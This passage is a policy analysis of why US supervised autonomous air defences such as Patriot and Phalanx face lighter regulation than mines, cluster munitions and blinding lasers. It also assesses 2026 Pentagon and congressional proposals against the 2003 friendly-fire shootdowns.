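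Even so, Hegseth's interim policy commits the United States to obeying the protocol. It is stricter in one respect, since it requires all mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, including those that soldiers lay by hand inside a fenced area. American rules on where to use mines have changed four times since 2014, while the protocol's figures have stayed the same. The mines may no longer meet those figures. The Stimson Center points out that the United States last made them in 1997 and that their failure rates are now unpredictable.

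### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions. Any that fail to explode can kill people for decades. In 2008 the Pentagon required cluster munitions used after 2018 to leave less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and allowed no waivers.

The department abandoned that deadline in November 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). Commanders may now use older weapons in extreme situations, and the department will keep those weapons until it has enough replacements. New purchases must still meet the 1% standard or have advanced features that reduce the danger from unexploded submunitions.

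The difference matters because forces use so many submunitions. American aircraft dropped 248,056 of them on Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002. A failure rate of 1% would have left about 2,500 unexploded. Mine clearance specialists have often reported rates of 10% to 30%, which would have left about 25,000 to 74,000.

The 1% rule was only Pentagon policy, so the Deputy Secretary could reverse it with a memorandum. CCW members tried to negotiate a binding limit on cluster munitions but failed in 2011. By then, a group of states led by Norway had negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW. It took effect in 2010, but the United States has not joined. The convention bans most cluster munitions but permits certain types that can detect and engage a single target. Its negotiators apparently thought that a weapon able to find its own target could be safer for civilians than one that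 scatters explosives over an area.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW has five protocols, each for a particular category of weapon (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as a seriously disabling and irreversible loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. It does not prohibit lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if one accidentally blinds somebody.

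States agreed on this ban before armies relied on such weapons. The United States joined the protocol in 2009 and remains bound by it.

| Weapon | Measurable threshold | Legal force for the United States | US policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | At most 10% fail to self-destruct in 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 work after 120 days | Treaty | Accepts the treaty's figures, with no geographic limit |
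| Cluster munitions | Less than 1% of submunitions unexploded | Pentagon policy | Under the 2017 policy, commanders may use older weapons that miss the standard |
| Blinding lasers | Designed to reduce vision permanently to below 20/200 | Treaty | Bound by the ban |
| Supervised autonomous weapons | None | Pentagon directive | General rules, with most weapons exempt from senior review |

Several explanations could account for the last row of the table. To be sufficient by itself, an explanation must identify what sets supervised weapons apart from the others. A comparison of only four kinds of weapon can't prove any explanation right, but it can show that one is incomplete.

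### Attacks too fast for people

The best-documented explanation is that these weapons stop attacks that people cannot respond to in time. The Directive's exemption depends on this reasoning, and many critics accept it. Human Rights Watch left missile defences out of its proposed ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions about lethal force but would exempt time-critical defences.

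But the Pentagon has also called mines and cluster munitions essential. Officials said cluster munitions made up as much as half of the artillery and rocket support available to some units. Yet the department accepted numerical standards for how reliably both weapons must work. Military need can explain why nobody banned Phalanx, but not why nobody set a standard for how well such a weapon must tell friend from enemy.

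The need for speed also justifies automatic firing better than it justifies loose criteria for identifying targets. A Patriot crew had about a minute to assess the Tornado in 2003, but the Army and its contractors had already had years to narrow the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile.

### Decades in service

Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx had been in service for about 30 years when CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. Armed forces had built their defences around these systems, and a weapon already depended on is harder to restrict. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this point about military programmes in general, saying they "acquire constituencies" as the department buys them.

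Scharre's description of the Directive as a "green light" for uses of autonomy that were already common is direct evidence that long service influenced it. For treaties, this explanation is an inference, and it fits poorly with the history of cluster munitions and mines. Armies had used cluster munitions since the Second World War, and mines for even longer, before states restricted them. The laser ban fits better because it came before the weapons were widespread. Long service probably made restrictions harder to agree on, but it did not prevent them when the harm was obvious.

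### A function rather than an object

Soldiers can count and destroy a stockpile of mines, but automatic mode is a setting. A Phalanx gun looks the same in any mode, so outsiders could hardly verify a limit on using automatic mode without a ship's logs or software, which governments guard closely. In September 2026, Turkey told the CCW's expert group that its final report should not require anyone to share source code, according to a United Nations transcript.

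Governments have also struggled to agree on what they would be regulating. Tan describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon tries to put AI into more of them. In September 2025, delegates in Geneva were still debating how to characterise the weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

Yet states have regulated weapons by how they function before. The 1996 protocol on mines defines a mine as a munition designed to be exploded by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or ...". It also prohibits mines designed to explode when someone uses an ordinary mine detector nearby. The protocol on laser weapons prohibits those designed to cause permanent blindness. States did not insist on inspections for the mine protocol, which relies instead on annual reports, consultations and each country's own laws.

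The disputes over definitions are well documented, but they concern autonomous weapons in general. The inference that they kept supervised weapons unregulated is fairly weak, because the Directive defined supervised weapons in 2012.

### The victims

Another possible explanation is that US air defences killed military aircrew in most of the incidents, even though almost all the people who died were civilians. Iran Air Flight 655 accounted for 290 deaths, while three airmen died in the Patriot shootdowns. But an American captain ordered the shot at the airliner, so it was easy to treat that disaster as a failure of judgement rather than of automation.

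Mines and explosive remnants of war do far more harm than supervised systems. They killed nearly 2,000 people in 2024, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. In Laos, unexploded submunitions have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties since the 1960s and 1970s, whereas a Patriot battery stops being dangerous once its crew switches it off.

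The CCW is meant to cover weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, as Le Poidevin notes in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). A system that mistakenly shoots down a pilot from its own side does not fit easily into either category. The laser ban shows that such treaties can protect soldiers, but only from enemy weapons. Governments already have good reasons to keep their own pilots alive, and may see no need to promise other countries that they will.

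This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the pattern of harm rather than on anything officials said. It also does not explain why civilian deaths led to no treaty response. Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, a case that Bode and Watts studied. Neither that disaster nor the loss of Flight 655 led states to limit the automation of air defences.

### Blaming the operators

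If investigators attribute an accident to a crew, the obvious remedy is to retrain the crew, which a military service can do without a new law. The Army responded to the Patriot shootdowns mainly by retraining crews.

Diplomats were similarly interested in who was responsible. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found that international discussion had mostly been about a possible "responsibility gap" when machines choose targets. UNIDIR thought this left out much of the danger from accidents. Even when a commander is fully responsible for a missile battery, the battery can still mistake a friendly jet for a missile.

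However, investigators blamed the technology as well as the crews in 2003. The British board criticised Patriot's software, and the Defense Science Board criticised both IFF and the system's largely automatic operation. Blaming users also has not prevented technical rules for other weapons. Hegseth's memo says that long-lived mines can remain a hazard indefinitely "when used irresponsibly", but it still requires mines that destroy themselves. The services' documented preference for retraining may have affected wider regulation, but this is an inference.

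### Errors too rare to measure

A wrong engagement is much rarer than an unexploded submunition, so it is much harder to test for. The table below shows how many consecutive successful trials a tester would need to be 95% confident that a weapon met each standard. The last standard is hypothetical.

| Standard | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 submunitions fail to explode | About 300 |
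| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 mines still work after 120 days | About 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 wrong shot per million encounters | About 3 million |

The cluster bombs that American aircraft dropped on Afghanistan held about 200 submunitions each, so two bombs could provide enough trials to test the 1% standard, if the submunitions failed independently. No test range can stage enough encounters between a battery and friendly aircraft, and the results would also depend on the air traffic, the enemy's weapons and the state of the IFF equipment.

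This difficulty separates supervised weapons from mines and cluster munitions more clearly than most of the other explanations do. Its role in preventing regulation is still an inference, because a technical obstacle to a rule doesn't show that officials considered the rule and gave up. Even simple failure rates have been disputed. Some manufacturers claimed that only 2% to 5% of their submunitions failed, far below what clearance specialists found on the ground.

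A rule can also be useful without containing an error rate. The mine protocol requires forces to record where they lay mines and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. A government can check whether its forces took these steps without calculating how many lives the steps saved. The Directive itself requires a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the Pentagon evidently thinks it can set some numbers.

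### Existing reviews

One explanation is that American officials considered existing law and weapons reviews sufficient, as they have openly argued. Horowitz defends the local-defence exemption on similar grounds.

The same argument could have been made about mines. When states negotiated the 1996 protocol, the law of war already prohibited attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, but the United States still accepted the protocol's extra technical rules. Legal review is also poorly suited to preventing fratricide. Lawyers ask whether forces can use a weapon against lawful targets without excessive harm to civilians, and an honest mistake that kills a friendly pilot may not violate the law of war. Safety tests are more relevant, but according to Hawley, the Army did not act on the results of its Patriot tests.

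Military need, long service, blame on users and confidence in existing law all applied to mines or cluster munitions too, so none of them is enough to explain why supervised weapons were regulated more lightly. The main differences are that supervised weapons leave no lasting danger to civilians and their errors are too rare to measure easily. Those two differences, combined with an urgent defensive purpose, probably explain most of the lighter treatment. Of these three factors, officials gave only the defensive purpose as a reason in the policy itself.

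### Why the Geneva talks looked to the future

CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017. The group's full name refers to "Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems", and "emerging" does not naturally describe older weapons such as a ship's gun from 1980.

Campaigners had encouraged this focus because they wanted a ban before fully autonomous weapons existed. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that few, if any, deployed weapons were autonomous "in any general way". Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that diplomats and lawyers often treated autonomy as a future problem when it was "a half-century-old reality".

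Diplomats may also have had a tactical reason not to regulate existing weapons. Any CCW member can block a decision, and Bode and Watts report that at least 89 states have air-defence systems. A proposal that threatened those systems would have created opponents among states that might otherwise support a treaty. This is again an inference, but it fits how both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch treated missile defences in 2012.

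The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is broader than the descriptions used in much of the debate. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit, since it can fire without its supervisor intervening. The group's members agreed to this wording only provisionally.

### The American position

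American delegates have repeatedly made three arguments, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point. They say that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, for instance in telling soldiers from civilians. They add that a fixed standard of control would weaken forces against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case.

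More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the group's session in March 2026. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". That phrase would be easier to apply to a supervised weapon, because an officer can show care in choosing an automatic mode without controlling any particular shot.

The argument about enemies is the least consistent with American practice elsewhere. An enemy may also lay mines that never destroy themselves, yet the United States accepts the mine protocol's limits on its own mines. The objection to a single fixed threshold is stronger, because a requirement suited to a drone that hunts vehicles near a town could be dangerous for a ship under missile attack. But this is a reason to set different rules for different weapons, as the mine protocol does for scattered and hand-laid mines.

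The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 the State Department issued a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

### The decision of November 2026

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Diplomats had doubted early that month that the group would agree on a final text, because the United States and Russia had objections. The official who introduced the group's chair to delegates said the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

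Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol. On the first day of the review conference in November, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were expected to oppose binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026).

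The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The decision is a real change because experts now have a deadline for drafting rules, after more than a decade of discussion. But one country can still block the result. If that happens, other states may write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as happened with cluster munitions, but it would not bind the United States unless it joined. The published accounts of the decision also do not make clear whether new rules would cover air defences already in service.

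### The case for lighter treatment

The best argument for regulating supervised defences lightly is that requiring human approval to fire would probably have prevented very few of the known mistakes. Only one of the known shootdowns, the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18 in 2003, is likely to have involved automatic fire.

A rule requiring crews to approve each shot could also lead to more deaths in a saturation attack, when they may have too little time to do so. Fixing the causes that recur in the accident reports, such as faulty IFF and poor data sharing, depends more on engineering and funding than on diplomacy. If something goes wrong, people on the ship or at the battery can switch the weapon off.

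This is a strong case against a ban, but nobody outside the military knows how many hours crews spend in automatic mode, and there may have been few automatic shootdowns partly because crews seldom use it. The argument also doesn't apply to standards for crew training or identification, which would still allow automatic fire.

### The case that weak control became normal

Bode and Watts think that, while diplomats discussed future weapons, governments came to accept a minimal human role through everyday use of air defences. They fear that if states now write a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" without examining these systems, they may approve the weak control that already exists, a harm that would not appear in accident figures.

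Horowitz counts switching Phalanx to automatic as an exercise of human judgement, which is reasonable for a gun that has only seconds to fire. But Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies the same flexible standard of human judgement to every weapon it covers, including those that attack. Klare observes in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that because this standard is undefined, officials have been able to insist for years that they are not building killer robots.

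The Lieber Institute's article gives an example of how weak human approval can become outside air defence. In the war in Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each human target recommended by a system called Lavender, often doing little more than confirming its choice. The consequences for civilians can be far worse than those of a mistaken shot at a missile. But Lavender is neither American nor an air-defence system, and the article does not trace its procedures to air-defence practice. The example therefore shows that nominal supervision can occur elsewhere, but not that Patriot or Phalanx set the precedent.

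To prove their claim, Bode and Watts would need cases in which officials used air defences to justify weaker control over another kind of weapon. The 2023 revision of the Directive comes closest, because it extended an exemption meant for defending people to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

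## What tighter rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Diplomats in Geneva have until 2028 to draft an accord that may not be binding, so any new limit on American supervised weapons before then will probably come from the Pentagon or Congress. Both took up the subject in June 2026, but most of their proposals concern newer weapons and would change little for existing air defences. Fairly modest ideas about testing crews and recording near misses would have helped most in 2003.

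### The order to revise the Directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review of it every year. The order is one paragraph of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest one that outsiders can read. The department may have missed the 3 September deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it.

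The memorandum does not mention air defences. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, the conditions in which Patriot's brittle software failed. If the new Directive applied that standard to supervised defences, the Army would have to show how a battery meant for heavy missile attacks behaves among thousands of friendly flights. The definition of controllability is much weaker, requiring only that people can monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". The Patriot crews of 2003 could arguably have met that standard, since they regained control after each shootdown.

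In June a defence official said that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and a strict requirement would end the automatic modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. The official was probably using the phrase loosely.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have good reasons to want reliable weapons, but the Army had the same reasons and, by Hawley's account, still failed to act on its Patriot tests. The yearly review may be the more useful part of the order. The Navy's findings on the Gettysburg came out almost three years after the Directive's last revision, and a regular review would give officials an occasion to use them.

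A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions. He first asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or AI targeting recommendations. He wanted answers by 26 June but had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, and no reply appears to have become public since.

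Gallego also raised the possibility that an enemy could deliberately manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally or local civilians, which could push the host country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He gave no example in the letter, and asked whether the department had studied the risk. But if interference between friendly radars did create a false missile track in 2003, an enemy might be able to produce one deliberately.

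### The Coons and Reed bill

Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. The Senate's defence bill drew on two of those bills.

Senate Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write a version of the Directive's senior review into law. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would review each autonomous weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The bill would concentrate the decision in one office, whereas the Directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Each approval would last three years.

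The bill is also meant to clarify what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is. It creates one level for weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and another for weapons whose failure would pose a moderate to high risk. Patriot would clearly belong in the higher one. But the bill doesn't specify what a person must do at either level, so the crew's duties remain as vague as before.

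In any case, most of the bill would not apply to Patriot. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment in order to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. This exemption is wider than the Directive's in two ways:

- **What the weapon defends.** The Directive requires the weapon to be defending a crewed platform or an installation with people in it. The bill has no such condition.
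- **What the exemption removes.** The Directive frees these weapons only from senior review. The bill would also free them from its own rules on human judgment, monitoring, testing and the means to shut a weapon down.

The Directive's general rules would still cover exempt weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite those rules without asking Congress. The bill itself prohibits all autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This prohibition would probably change little, because the Army could argue that choosing automatic mode was itself an exercise of judgment.

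The exemption removes a useful check. If a three-year limit had applied to Patriot from the end of the 1991 Gulf War, officials would have had to review it again at least three times before the invasion of Iraq. They would have had to check that its targeting logic allowed for risks to "nontargets", and the broad criteria that matched the Tornado are directly relevant to that check. These reviews take place in offices, so they would not have slowed any crew under attack, although they might have delayed some upgrades.

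Another clause would allow a weapon to operate without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. This standard is close to Lewis's idea of judging weapons by their error rates. But mistaken engagements are too rare for tests to show which of two air-defence systems is safer, so the Secretary's finding would have to rest on simulations and expert opinion.

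### Senator Kelly's bill

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced S. 4682, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June. Its last section says that nothing in it prohibits autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats, provided human supervision "remains part of the operational design". That protects automatic modes from a ban, but it does not excuse the services from the bill's other duties. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx would all have to comply with these:

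- Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets, assessing threats and carrying out engagements by hand.
- Crews would retrain when the software changed.
- Weapons would record the data and logic behind each choice of target, along with what the operator did.
- Operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its displays without fear of reprisal.
- A central repository would collect malfunctions and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire.

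Kelly's bill would also require the Pentagon's test office to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Outsiders could then compare a military service's claims about human supervision with those standards.

But the bill has large gaps. Its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design", which lets a service decide that its own weapon cannot meet them. The test office would have to certify only weapons that can choose and engage targets without human supervision. Patriot can fire with nobody at the console, but the Army would no doubt argue that it is exempt because a supervisor is always assigned. The office would also take on this work while facing a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

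### The defence bill

The senators' best chance of turning these ideas into law was the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for most of the department's activities (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows Coons and Reed but also includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's part as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

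The committee's draft requires that people can supervise a weapon, stop it, and control it manually if the automation fails. It also requires records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Arms Control Association does not mention whether the committee kept the exemption for supervised defences. That detail matters more for Patriot than anything else in the draft, because the two bills the draft draws on treat such weapons very differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that one draft of the defence bill still lacked clear standards for testing and deploying advanced AI.

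The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead order the Pentagon to extend the Directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Poor planning contributed to both of the 2003 shootdowns, but the committee was worried about AI that draws up target lists and operational plans. Its proposal would not require anyone to route friendly aircraft away from a missile battery.

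On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that combined the work of the two chambers. Its announcement does not say which of the rules on autonomous weapons survived. The House released a version on the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything. None of the proposals in this table was law at that point:

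| Bill | What would become law | Supervised defences | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Review before development and fielding, renewed every three years | Exempt from nearly everything | Largely absorbed into the Senate committee's draft |
| Kelly (S. 4682) | Crew tests, records, an incident repository, and certification of unsupervised weapons | Covered, except by certification | Partly absorbed into the Senate committee's draft |
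| Senate defence bill (S. 4784) | A mixture of the two above | Unclear from published summaries | Negotiated text released |
| House defence bill (H.R. 8800) | In the committee's version, a Directive that also covers mission planning | No known change | Passed the House on 22 July; negotiated text released |

### Certification, principles and definitions

Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that weapons should pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would address Hawley's complaint that serious evaluation comes too late, and it would happen while the Pentagon has the most influence over the manufacturer. A sceptical certifier might have questioned the use of Safeguard's automatic logic in Patriot.

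But a certifier at that stage can judge only a design or a prototype. The Army made automatic engagement the default in 2002, about 18 years after it first fielded Patriot, and no certifier could have anticipated that at the time of the original contract. Certification would be more useful if it had to be repeated for each major upgrade, such as Patriot's ballistic-missile upgrade of 1988.

Other proposals concern how commanders use a weapon rather than how engineers design it. Robert Work proposed principles for commanders in 2021, as did Brennan Deveraux of the Army War College in 2026. Such principles could fill the largest gap in the Directive, which gives almost no guidance on when automatic mode is appropriate. For example, crews could be allowed to use it only when they expect more missiles than they can handle one at a time. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days in 2003,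 so under that rule most batteries would probably have stayed in semi-automatic mode most of the time.

The Army's original guidance against automatic mode did not last after the apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. To last through a successful war, a new principle would need to be an order that names the officer who must approve exceptions.

Tan argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions. This might settle some arguments about new drones, but it would do little about the weapons involved in 2003, because Patriot has plainly fitted the definition of a supervised weapon since 2012. It would be more useful to define the words that decide who is exempt. "Saturation", for instance, could have a test like this:

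*an attack is a saturation attack if number of attackers × seconds to approve each shot > seconds available*

In the earlier example of a ship's gun, the crew has 42 seconds and needs 10 to approve firing at each missile. Six missiles would take 60 seconds, so the attack would count as saturation, but three would take only 30 and would not. Neither shootdown in 2003 would have met this test, since each crew believed it faced a single missile. However, the exemption also covers "time-critical" attacks, and one fast missile can be time-critical. A strict definition of saturation would achieve little unless officials also defined "time-critical."

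### Would any of this have prevented the shootdowns of 2003?

The table applies each proposal to the two fatal cases. The last row describes a rule that is in neither Kelly's bill nor Coons and Reed's.

| Proposal | Tornado | F/A-18 | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed's reviews | No change, because Patriot would be exempt | No change, for the same reason | None |
| Kelly's training and records | Crew more likely to doubt the missile label | Crew more likely to examine the track first | Training time |
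| Certification before a contract | Possibly narrower criteria for missiles | Possibly more ways to steer automatic mode | Slower purchases |
| A principle limiting automatic mode | Little change, since the crew apparently approved the shot | Readying the launchers would not have fired a missile | Possible late shots in a heavy attack |
| Clearer definitions | No change | No change | Almost none |
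| Mandatory data sharing and IFF checks | Possibly a warning that the transponder was dead | The E-3's identification might have reached the battery | Money, and some delay to missions |

A limit on automatic mode is the only proposal that would have directly interrupted the launch against the F/A-18. An operator would have had to approve the shot, which would have created a chance to catch the mistake. But two batteries had reported a missile, and the limit would not have supplied the missing information, so the operator might well have approved it.

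The Tornado shootdown would have been harder to prevent with any rule about firing modes. The minimum decision time that Americans for Responsible Innovation favours might have helped by making the crew wait. But the group would exempt time-critical defences, and that exemption would have applied because the software had labelled the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. Any exemption for urgent threats has this weakness when the system's own classification determines what counts as urgent.

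The most serious omission from the two Senate bills is aircraft identification. Despite the failures of 2003 and 2024, neither bill mentions identification friend or foe (IFF) or requires air-defence systems to share data about aircraft. Legislators may regard identification as an engineering problem rather than a question of human control. Improving it would be expensive but would not take time away from a crew under attack.

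Kelly's repository would address the problem indirectly. Had the bill been in force, the near misses that Hawley heard about after the 1991 Gulf War would have gone into a central record that officials had to analyse. Sailors on the Gettysburg could have used the bill's reporting channel to warn about their IFF before December 2024.

The repository would still not produce an error rate, because the bill does not require the department to record the hours crews spend in each mode or how many friendly aircraft come within range. A rise in reports might mean only that crews had become more honest. Requiring the department to record hours by mode would be a small amendment and would make the data far more useful. The briefings to Congress would also be classified.

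Kelly's crew tests could produce a real measurement much sooner. The bill intends them mainly to keep operators able to work without the automation, but instructors could also plant false tracks in them. Suppose a crew passes only if it rejects 29 of these in a row. A crew that normally approves one false track in ten has a probability of passing of:

*0.9^29 = 0.047, or about 5%*

So 29 planted tracks are enough to expose a fairly careless crew. But a good crew that approves only one false track in 50 would still fail 44% of the time, so a fairer test would use more tracks and allow a few mistakes. It would also have to include real missiles, since otherwise a crew could pass by refusing to fire at anything.

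### The hurry to stop drones

While senators drafted these safeguards, the Pentagon was trying to field weapons against small drones faster. Many of these weapons could qualify for the local-defence exemption, and the military does need them. Its installations reported 230 drone incursions between September 2023 and September 2024 and about 420 over roughly the same period a year later, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

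Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 treats delay as a risk. It calls for a single approval process that would cut the time for clearing tested software from months to days or weeks, Vincent reports. The counter-drone task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved fixes for use in every weapon safety review. Sharing these records could prevent accidents, because a fault found at one base would become known at the others. It could also spread a mistake if reviewers everywhere relied on the same flawed assessment.

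The reviews may also become less independent. Under the corrected November memo, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser, and the memo no longer mentions coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. Vincent found no official explanation, and the change may be purely administrative. But the Department of Defense's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives a single manager oversight of both the task force and the group that develops autonomous weapons, so the people responsible for speed will also oversee the records of known hazards.

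In February 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a Pentagon laser to shoot down what they took for drug cartels' drones but were actually metallic party balloons, The Cipher Brief reports. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the civil aviation authorities. People apparently made this mistake, so it is not evidence against automatic modes, but it does show that everyday objects are more common in the sky over an American base than over a battlefield.

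Even a low error rate can make a large share of warnings false in such places. Suppose that sensors around the country pick up 100 harmless objects for each of the 420 drones, and that the software mistakes 1% of those objects for drones. It would produce 420 false warnings and 420 correct ones. Most of the false warnings would concern birds and balloons, but a few might concern helicopters or light aircraft with people aboard. A weapon in automatic mode would fire at all of these objects unless its supervisor stopped it each time.

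Congress may set some limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, and a rule on identifying aircraft before firing would fit naturally there. A repository like Kelly's would also help balance the "risk of inaction" reports that Hegseth ordered, by showing how often a weapon approved in a hurry had selected the wrong target.
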